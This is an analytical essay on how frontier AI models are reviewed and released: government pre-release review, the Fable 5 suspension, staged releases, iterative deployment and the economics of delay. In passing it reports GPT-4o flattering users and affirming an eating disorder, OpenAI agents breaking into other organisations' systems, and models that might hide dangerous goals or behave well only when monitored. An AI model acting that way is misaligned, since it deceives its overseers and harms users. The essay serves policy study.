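The order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still worried that government involvement in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing the administration because the Defense Department had labeled it a supply chain risk. A company in that position may not feel free to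 decline a voluntary review.

The administration finished the framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but did not publish it. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported that many details were confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it, and called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Keeping the test questions secret is easy to justify, since a developer could train its model to pass or fail them. Keeping the review procedure secret seems harder to justify, because outsiders need to know it to tell whether the government treats companies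 equally.

The government's two best-known interventions came before the framework was ready.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company, effective immediately, to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff, from Fable 5 and a more tightly restricted related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

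Users had access to Fable 5 for three days and then lost it for 19. Fable 5 was the newest version for 84 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the suspension took up more than a fifth of that time. The suspension was also more disruptive than a delay before launch would have been, because some customers had probably begun to rely on the model.

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. The obvious use of such a suspension is to repair the safeguard and test the repair, though some of the time probably went to negotiation. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. If the government had tied the end of the suspension to a successful test of the repair, Anthropic and its customers would have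 known what had to happen before the model could return.

A 30-day review might not have prevented the problem. A cyber capability benchmark provides little evidence of whether a model's safeguards can resist a jailbreak. Even reviewers who attacked the safeguards directly might miss a jailbreak that many more users would find within days.

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, his administration used a separate power, export controls, to remove a model from the market. Developers therefore have a reason to cooperate with the voluntary process even if they dislike it.

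### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began discussing GPT-5.6 with the government about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. On 26 June, the company opened a limited preview to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The restrictions covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, including its cheaper models. The administration had lifted them by 8 July, and OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July.

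The preview lasted 13 days, one day short of the 14 that some in the industry had wanted for the whole review. But the government had known about the model for roughly six weeks when it was released to the public. How much the earlier notice helped depends on what officials could do in the first month. OpenAI wrote that it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities". If that meant a meeting or a demonstration, testers would have learned much less than by running their own tasks.

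The government wanted the delay so that intelligence agencies could identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to a report by The Information that TechSpot summarized. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI tested the model and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI also continued its own testing during the preview. The delay was a better-defined use of time than the Fable suspension because it had a known tester and a specific question to answer.

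Restricting access to about 20 companies also let OpenAI see how the model performed in real use. But such a small group is unlikely to reveal how criminals would misuse it, especially since the government had approved every member. OpenAI said this was not its preferred way to release models and that the government was acting before finishing its standards. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether the government lifted the restrictions because the model passed a particular test or because officials had no more questions.

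### Fixed periods and rules tied to evidence

A fixed review period helps developers and the agency plan. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advice from the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release timelines. A developer can then book outside experts, schedule its marketing and tell customers when to expect the model, and the agency can plan its staffing. A fixed maximum also limits how long officials can delay a company they dislike, which partly answers Londoño's concern.

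A fixed review period is rarely the right length for a particular model. Suppose the period is 30 days, and a developer submits a slightly cheaper version of an existing model. If three days of automated tests show that it is weaker at every relevant task, the other 27 days add almost nothing. Suppose the developer's next model gives an ambiguous result in a study with human experts, and repeating the study would take eight weeks. If the review still ends after 30 days, the developer can release the model even though it needs more testing.

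The EU Code requires an acceptable result before release, however long that takes. It also allows developers to do less work on a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. The weakness is that somebody has to judge the result. Under the Code, the developer judges it first and has a commercial reason to find the evidence sufficient. If a government agency decided instead, it could keep asking for more evidence indefinitely, and its officials would have little to gain from approving a model that might later cause harm.

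Regulators can combine a fixed deadline with the option to extend it. American merger law makes companies wait 30 days before completing a large deal, and the authorities can extend the wait by asking for more information. An AI review could similarly end after 30 days unless the agency identified a specific result that needed more work and said how long the work would take. Most developers would know when their review would end, and the agency would have more time to examine ambiguous results. The company could challenge the agency's reason for any extension.

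The American order sets a maximum, giving the government "up to" 30 days, so a quick review can end early, while the EU Code's 20 business days are a minimum meant to protect testers from being rushed. A government that wants thorough tests and short delays could adopt both limits, provided that testing starts early enough.

### Is 30 days too long?

The strongest practical objection to the American 30-day review period is that frontier models don't stay at the frontier for long. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6, and Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5. A 30-day review would take up more than half of the first gap and 36% of the second. The 90-day period in the May draft would have been longer than either. If METR's time horizons double every 3.5 months, they grow by about 21% in 30 days.

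A review delays each model without necessarily making releases less frequent. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 56 days and trains the next one while the last spends 30 days in review. Models that are ready on days 0, 56 and 112 reach partners on days 30, 86 and 142, which are still 56 days apart. However, customers always have a model that is 30 days older than it could have been.

The added delay can also be much shorter than the review. If the government starts testing a near-final checkpoint 20 days before the developer finishes its own tests, a 30-day review adds only 10 days. But if the developer keeps improving the model during the review, the government may approve something different from what customers receive. If the developer freezes the model instead, a month of improvements has to wait for the next version.

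This reply works only if the government can review several models at once. If five developers each submitted a model every 70 days and each review took 30 days, an average of about two reviews would be under way at any time (5 × 30/70). If the government reviewed every variant, it would have had 10 to 12 new models to review in September 2026 alone. CAISI, which dates from 2023, had completed more than 40 assessments by May, an average of only one or two a month. A queue could make the real delay much longer than 30 days or force the agency to rush its reviews.

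The threshold for which models need review matters as much as the length of the review. A high threshold would keep the number of reviews manageable and exempt most minor releases, but it could also exempt a model that becomes dangerous once users connect it to better tools. Grouping models built on the same base into one review would also reduce the workload.

If a model is good at finding software vulnerabilities, a 30-day delay also makes defenders outside the government wait for it, and better scheduling cannot prevent this. The order reduces the problem by giving trusted partners access before the public, but they still get the model after the government. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what reviewers are likely to find and whether they can act on it in time. Thirty days is easier to justify for a model near the threshold for serious cyberattacks than for a cheaper version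 of a model the government has already tested.

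## What is the case for small, frequent releases?

A developer that often releases small improvements can learn how people use each model before it builds a much stronger one. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment and has argued for versions of it for years.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-6

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model whose text was unusually convincing for its time. Because the company feared misuse, it first released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The largest, with about 1.5 billion, followed in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases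 left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Staged release now usually means giving a single model to a small group first, rather than giving everyone a weaker version first as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

Outside researchers used the nine months of GPT-2's staged release to study how people might misuse it. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of its text out of ten, and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72 while the largest scored 6.91. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI gave this small increase as a reason to release the largest version, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release taught OpenAI a good deal about detecting GPT-2's text, but its detection tool was about 95% accurate, and the company had estimated that a working system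 would need at least 99.9%. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the last few months of waiting probably kept little from a determined attacker.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a more general argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that is generally smarter than humans. He wrote that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations, and that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt. In another copy of the essay, he added that many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon but develop slowly from there. An early start would leave less spare computing power that could fuel a sudden advance. He also said OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment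 if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had held back GPT-2 because it then expected AGI to arrive suddenly. It now expected a continuous series of models and planned to learn from each how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting GPT-2's history, Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that GPT-2's staged release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If Brundage is right, iterative deployment can include months of deliberate waiting.

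OpenAI's leaders still defended the policy in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that to develop the technology further, "we need to see it in the real world". His argument is about making products better as much as making them safer. At a conference on 18 November, Altman argued that the only known way to make AI safe is to confront reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. He described the incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' systems as learning experiences.

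Twelve days later, OpenAI published an essay proposing a more cautious principle, that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A developer that follows this principle can still learn from how people use its models, but it cannot wait until after a release to find out which safeguards a threshold requires.

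The case for iterative deployment combines three claims:

- Real use reveals faults that tests miss.
- Society adapts better to several small changes than to one large one.
- Each new model differs little from one that the developer already understands.

### What real use can reveal

Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 conversations. A developer that tests the model in 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 5,000 times in the first week.

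Users also try things that testers did not think of. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* gives two examples. People got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users.

Some faults found after a release could have been found before it. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77* reports that the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and "within hours" found jailbreaks that worked across the model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release.

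Internal use can also reveal faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company wrote that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode supports introducing a model gradually, but it is weak evidence for public release because the failures appeared during internal use.

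Real use is a poor test for rare, severe misuse. Suppose 100 capable people a year try to carry out a serious attack with a model's help, and each has a 25% chance of success. About eight would try in the first month, and the chance that all eight failed would be 10%. A month without a successful attack would be weak evidence of safety, and weaker still if attacks took longer than a month to prepare. Developers have been replacing their best models every two to three months, so a developer could release its next model before it had any useful evidence about whether people were misusing the last one in this way.

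Other harms stay hidden because nobody reports them. A criminal has no reason to tell the developer that a model helped, and a user who enjoys bad advice may rate it highly. A model that behaves well when it detects monitoring could also look safe in the developer's records. In 2019, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat from GPT-2.

Finally, a developer cannot reverse some harms after discovering them. If a user has learned from a model how to produce a weapon, they keep that knowledge after the developer withdraws the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (its trained parameters), as OpenAI did with GPT-2, other people can keep running the model even after the developer removes it from its own service.

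### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update shows how quickly users can expose a visible fault. The company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

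OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

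The update had generally scored well on standard sets of questions, including those that measured behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test and went ahead with the launch.

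By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a partial fix. On Monday, four days after the rollout began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altman announced on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

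OpenAI then changed how it approves launches:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a harmful personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement.
- Launch tests include one for sycophancy.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that OpenAI found the fault in three days and reversed it in about five. The update was small, the previous version was still available, and the company learned to test for a problem it had discussed internally but never measured before a launch. If OpenAI had saved up a year of changes for one release, the cause would have been harder to find, and reversing the release would have taken a year of improvements away from users.

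Critics can reply that the update was small and still passed every check that mattered to the launch decision. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The A/B test was already a staged release, and it made the decision worse because it measured whether users liked the model, when the fault was sycophancy. Testing the model on more people with the same measure would probably have given the same result.

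The quick recovery also depended on the type of fault. Flattery was common, easy to see and embarrassing enough that users complained about it in public. If the update had made the model slightly more useful to people designing a biological weapon, three days of monitoring would probably not have revealed the change.

### Can society keep up with small steps?

Small, frequent releases give the public the same total improvement in smaller steps. If METR's time horizons double every 3.5 months, a developer that releases a model every two months lengthens the time horizon by about 50% with each release, while one that releases every six months more than triples it.

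Frequent releases let the public find out sooner what new models can do. Leaving aside testing time, if a developer releases a model every two months, the public is on average one month behind its newest model, compared with three months if it releases every six months. The extra two months could matter a great deal to people who fix vulnerable software, since they can use each new model to look for weaknesses.

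Many institutions need far longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* observes that criminal justice, insurance and child protection agencies still mostly make predictions with decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are harder to check for safety. California enacted its frontier AI law 34 months after ChatGPT's launch. At the pace of 2026, a developer would replace its best model at least 11 times in that period. Gradual releases give lawmakers real examples to work from, which they would not have if developers kept everything secret. But no realistic release schedule gives a legislature time to respond to one model before the next arrives.

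Slow adoption also protects people to some extent. A hospital that takes years to approve new software will not be harmed by a faulty update that lasts five days. But criminals don't need approval, so they may adapt to a new model faster than the institutions that defend against them.

### The gap between internal and public models

If a developer delays a release but keeps improving and using its models internally, outsiders fall further behind. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay, argues that this gap can do more harm than the delay prevents. It appeared on AI Futures Notes, a blog for less polished research from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The author writes in a personal capacity and calls the conclusion tentative.

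The argument concerns AI that could eventually seize power, either for its own goals or for a small group of people:

1. A developer starts using a new model internally, where it helps with AI research.
2. The model helps build a more capable successor and influences that successor's goals.
3. Officials or company staff test the successor before its public release. If it has dangerous goals, it acquired them during step 2, and it may by now be able to hide them or influence the people who decide on its release.

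Delaying release at step 3 is therefore too late to prevent the danger, and it leaves the public knowing less about what happens inside the company. It also keeps the best models from outside safety researchers and concentrates the models' power in fewer hands. The author thinks that giving early access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, misses most of the benefits of public release.

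The author judges misuse by people differently, depending on the timescale. In the near term, delay is good because it keeps the first dangerous models away from attackers. In the medium term, its effect is unclear because public use shows which risks are real and lets more defenders prepare. In the long term, delay is likely, though not conclusively, bad, because the worst weapons may come from technology that future AI invents, and society's general understanding of AI may then matter more than any particular defence.

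A developer could instead always keep its public models well behind the frontier so that defenders have the better tools. This might reduce misuse, but it would cost a lot of revenue and require great discipline. If the developer ever released a much stronger model, society would be less prepared than if it had seen the models in between.

The essay also notes that rivals can use a public model in their own research or train their models on its outputs, which speeds up everyone. This may be the largest drawback of early release. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh it, but doesn't estimate either.

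Two of the essay's examples are the US government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which were still in force when it appeared but ended within weeks. If horizons double every 3.5 months, they grow by about 13% in the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable and 9% in the 13 days of GPT-5.6's limited preview. Developers themselves probably create a much larger gap. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guesses that the public typically learns of a new capability three to nine months after it first exists, during which horizons would grow between 1.8-fold and 5.9-fold. Government reviews of a few weeks are therefore a small part of the problem the essay describes.

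Frequent releases also do not guarantee a small gap between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a day after it announced that it was holding back a more advanced model, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Customers got a new model, but the gap stayed the same.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) recommends nearly the opposite timing. He models the choice from the point of view of people alive today, many of whom could benefit from medical and other advances. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Such a pause would temporarily widen the gap between the developer's internal models and those available to the public. The argument in AI Futures Notes would count against the pause if the developer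 used the model for AI research during it, but might not if internal work slowed too.

That condition is the most useful part of the essay for a developer setting a schedule. A delay is easier to defend if the developer also restricts how its own staff and systems use the model. OpenAI came close to this in September 2026, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models around the time it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

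### How small are the steps?

OpenAI's claim that it learns from each model how to make the next one safe is most convincing when the two models are similar. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6, yet its *Safety overview* describes the new model as "a significant step up in cyber capabilities" and the first to reach its Critical threshold. OpenAI had to strengthen its protections considerably before the release. An essay OpenAI published the same month predicts further jumps "of equal or larger magnitude" over the next few years.

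A small improvement in general ability can also cause a large increase in danger. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed. A model that completes each step 80% of the time carries out the whole attack 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A developer that looked only at per-step scores might describe the change from 90% to 95% as minor.

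The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, complained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) that OpenAI had not made clear what it meant by "continuous" progress. Continuous progress can still be fast, and capability could change enormously in the two months between releases without a sudden jump. Altman's 2023 essay also allowed for this, since he expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it began slowly.

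Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, doubted that staged release was of much use while few releases advanced the frontier substantially. If a new model can do little that existing ones cannot, restricting it to a small group for a few weeks prevents little harm. He expected staged release to become important once models showed warning signs of dangerous capabilities, because modest improvements could then make catastrophic misuse possible. It also matters more if the developer is bad at assessing risks before release or at blocking misuse afterwards, and he thought no developer was doing both very well.

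He tentatively recommended releasing a frontier model at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding, or giving fuller access only to trusted users or to a group small enough to monitor closely. Users can usually build their own scaffolding, so a developer that wanted to prevent this would have to make them use its own interface, or cap and monitor their requests.

GPT-6 Astra met his condition. OpenAI gave it first to a limited set of organizations and promised access for paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also reserved the model's strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. A few days may be enough to notice a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but a first stage limited to approved organizations is unlikely to reveal criminal misuse, because those organizations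 are unlikely to attempt the crimes OpenAI was worried about. The lasting restriction on cyber capabilities probably did more to reduce misuse than the short first stage.

### When small changes add up

If a policy requires a full evaluation only after a large change, a series of small releases can add up to a very different model without triggering one.

Suppose the limit is a fourfold increase in effective compute and each update adds 50%. If the developer compares each version only with the previous one, no update comes near the limit, but after four updates the model has 5.1 times the effective compute of the last fully evaluated version. Anthropic's former rule avoided this by measuring growth from the last comprehensive assessment. OpenAI's policy covers updates with unexpectedly large gains, so a series of updates that each brought the expected gain might never qualify.

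Statistical error makes it harder to see small gains accumulate across updates. Suppose a developer scores each version on 50 tasks, and each update adds 4 percentage points to a success rate of around 50%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so the developer cannot tell any version from its predecessor. If it compares every version with the last fully evaluated one, the expected rise reaches 20 points at the fifth update, which is large enough to distinguish from error.

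Behaviour can drift in the same way. Small releases make each fault easier to reverse, but they can make a slow change harder to notice. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all aimed at its personality and helpfulness. The company checked for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons only when a model was potentially at the frontier. Users noticed the April update because ChatGPT's manner changed suddenly. If the same change had been spread over five updates, they might have got used to it, and OpenAI would have had fewer complaints to learn from.

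Changes can also interact within one update, as they did in GPT-4o. Ten changes make 45 possible pairs, and many larger combinations. A team cannot realistically test them all separately, so it has to test the combined model thoroughly, using measures that cover more than what each change was meant to do.

Requiring a full evaluation of every update would solve the accumulation problem but slow releases considerably. Between 22 September and 26 October 2026, OpenAI made four launches, one of which introduced a new interface for GPT-6. If each had needed four weeks of testing, one after another, the work would have taken 16 weeks instead of five. Developers would then have good reason to group changes into larger releases, which would bring back the large steps that iterative deployment is meant to avoid.

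A cumulative limit, combined with quick tests and a calendar limit, takes less work than fully evaluating every release. The developer keeps a running total of what has changed since the last full evaluation and runs another before the total passes the limit. In the example of 50% updates, the developer could release three updates between full evaluations and would have to test fully before the fourth. The total has to include new tools, wider access and weaker safeguards as well as training.

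## When is it worth delaying a release?

A developer can use a delay to find faults in a model, to fix them, or to give other people time to prepare. Customers go without the better model in the meantime, so a delay is worth continuing only while it reduces expected harm faster than the loss to customers grows.

### How long to test

Suppose a finished model has a serious fault with probability p, and releasing it with that fault would do harm worth H. Each day of delay costs b. If the fault exists, testers find it at a steady rate λ, so the chance that they still haven't found it after t days is e^(−λt). Once they find it, they can fix it cheaply. The total expected cost is then:

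bt + pHe^(−λt)

Each extra day adds b to the cost of delay and reduces the expected harm, but by less than the day before. The developer should stop when another day would cost more than it saves. The best testing time is:

t* = ln(λpH/b) / λ

If λpH is no larger than b, even the first day of testing loses more value than it saves, so the best testing time is zero.

Take b = 1, p = 0.02 and H = 5,000. If one unit is $1 million, a delay costs $1 million a day, and there is a 2% chance of a fault that would do $5 billion of harm. The expected harm without any testing is 100 units. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the tests:

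| Rate λ | Average time to find a fault | Best testing time | Cost of delay | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 days | 23 days | 23 | 10 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 20 days | 32 days | 32 | 20 | 52 |
| 0.01 | 100 days | 0 days | 0 | 100 | 100 |

As tests get slower, the best delay first grows, because testers need more time to find the same share of faults, and then shrinks. In this example, it peaks at about 37 days, when testers need about 37 days on average to find a fault, and falls to zero when they need 100.

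Greater worry about a model therefore justifies delaying its release only if the developer would learn something from the extra time. Suppose new evidence doubles the chance of a fault to 4%. At λ = 0.1, the developer should test for seven days longer. At λ = 0.01, the best testing time rises from zero to 69 days, but that testing lowers the total expected cost only from 200 to 169. If the tests cannot detect this kind of fault, λ is zero and testing is not worthwhile, however worried the developer is.

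The assumption that faults can be fixed quickly has little effect on the best testing time. If a repair delayed the release by 60 more days, finding the fault would save 4,940 units instead of 5,000, and the best testing time at λ = 0.1 would change by about three hours. The assumption that testing finds faults at a steady rate is more doubtful. If the tests can never find half of the possible faults, the best testing time at λ = 0.1 falls to 16 days, and an expected harm of 60 remains when testing ends.

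### Release, restrict or withhold

The formula also assumes that the developer will eventually release the model to everyone. When the developer learns little from testing, it can instead restrict the model to selected users, or withhold it and wait for the next version.

Skipping a version now means a shorter wait for the next one, because releases have sped up. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If the next version arrives in 49 days without the fault, and each day of waiting counts as a loss of 1, skipping a version gives a loss of 49. That is much less than the loss of 100 from releasing an untested model at λ = 0.01, and slightly less than the loss of 52 from testing at λ = 0.05. Testing is still the best choice at λ = 0.1. If the next version were 170 days away, skipping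 one would be the worst choice in all three cases.

Restricting access can be better still. Suppose limiting the model to vetted users keeps 40% of its benefits and cuts the expected harm from 100 to 5. Over 49 days, the developer gives up about 29 units of benefit and accepts 5 of expected harm, for a total loss of 34.

Limiting a release to vetted users works only if the harm comes from people the developer can keep out. A vetted security company is unlikely to use a model to attack a hospital. But if the model itself misbehaves during ordinary work, it will do so for vetted users too. A smaller group of users may watch the model more closely, but the developer still has to fix it.

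For a possible catastrophe, the formula can give testing periods that are too long to be practical. If H is ten times as large and λ is 0.01, the best testing time is 230 days, and the developer could have produced four newer models by then. The developer would do better to withhold the model and spend the time building faster tests.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may be harmful, which is a similar problem on a larger scale. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology can switch back, but the others are stuck with it and the damage continues. People become more confident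 that there won't be a disaster with each year that passes without one.

Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and extending it to others as confidence grows. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, an average wait of 20 years if there is one, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

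There are two reasons why a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. One is that it does more harm if it goes wrong, assuming that damage grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. The testing formula gives the same result. Suppose a developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, but bears the whole cost of delay. At λ = 0.1, the best testing time for the developer is zero days, while the best for society is 23 days.

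The paper's figures of 40 and 60 years are little help in deciding how long to hold back a single model. In its example, two months without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one from 20% to 19.9%. If people learned that slowly about AI models, a delay of a few weeks would be almost useless. A short delay is therefore justified only if it is used for tests that find problems much faster than waiting does.

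Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that people learn about a technology's dangers at the same speed however little they use it. He calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

His model has two periods. Suppose using the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if it is harmful. A planner who sees a 30% chance of harm expects to lose 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2). But full adoption reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. If the planner can then withdraw it, the second period is worth 1 with a 70% chance and nothing otherwise, or 0.7 on average. Adopting at once is therefore worth 0.5 overall, even though the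 planner would reject the technology if there were nothing to learn.

The result changes if nobody can withdraw the technology later. With the same benefit and damage, a planner who sees a 20% chance of harm should begin with about two-thirds of full adoption, and one who sees a 26% chance should begin with just under half. Partial adoption is best in both cases because the planner can learn by doing. Without any learning, the planner should adopt fully in the 20% case and not at all in the 26% case.

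Acemoglu and Lensman accept in their conclusion that early adoption may help people learn but may also increase the risk, and they suggest that future work study experiments in a few sectors. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which presents Gans's view for general readers, similarly recommends more small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than a pause. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can discover a given harm without using the technology.

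Whether it is worth delaying an AI model's release depends on the harm in question. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess before real use. A few more weeks of laboratory tests would reveal little about these harms, so preventing them is a poor reason to hold back one version. Tests can reveal much more about whether a model obeys limits on its task, because testers can set up the task and watch what the model does.

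Neither releasing a model nor waiting is a good way to learn about rare attacks. Gans assumes that full adoption in the first period exposes any harm, but rare, severe misuse can stay hidden through months of public use. Waiting would help only if somebody used the time to build better tests or defences.

### Buying time for defenders

A delay can make a model less dangerous without changing the model. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain that software can use the delay to fix those flaws before attackers get a similar tool.

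Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, combine them and write working attacks. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave it to roughly 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, in a programme named Project Glasswing. R&D World reports the results of the first month:

- Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found.
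- Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team judged the rate of false alarms to be better than that of human testers.
- Across all the partners, the model flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws of high or critical severity.

The testing formula also applies to this kind of delay if λ is the rate at which defenders repair the flaws that attackers would use. If repairs remove 5% of the remaining danger each day, the example again gives 32 days. Further delay stops helping once attackers have a similar model from another source, no matter how many flaws remain.

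By early June, OpenAI also had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it too limited to approved security partners. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to the public that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. This version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June, which gave Anthropic's partners a head start of six to ten weeks over everyone else. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

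The head start gave partners time to make many repairs. Fixing 10,000 flaws in ten weeks would take about 140 repairs a day, or roughly three per partner. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, so large software companies could plausibly work at that pace. Because hundreds of millions of people use these companies' products, the repairs also protected people without access to the model.

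But R&D World reports how many flaws the model flagged across all partners, not how many the partners repaired. A repair also protects only the people who install it. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but a hospital or power company may run old software for years. Companies outside the programme had to wait until June to use the model on their own code, and the public version had safeguards that could block some legitimate security work.

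These totals also don't measure the benefit of the delay, because the same partners could have used a public model to find the same flaws. Restricting access helped only with flaws that attackers would have found and exploited before the partners could repair them, and nobody can count those. The restriction was probably still worthwhile, because even a few working attacks on a major operating system could have done a great deal of damage. The downside was moderate, since most of the public got a closely related model within ten weeks.

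### Restricting one capability

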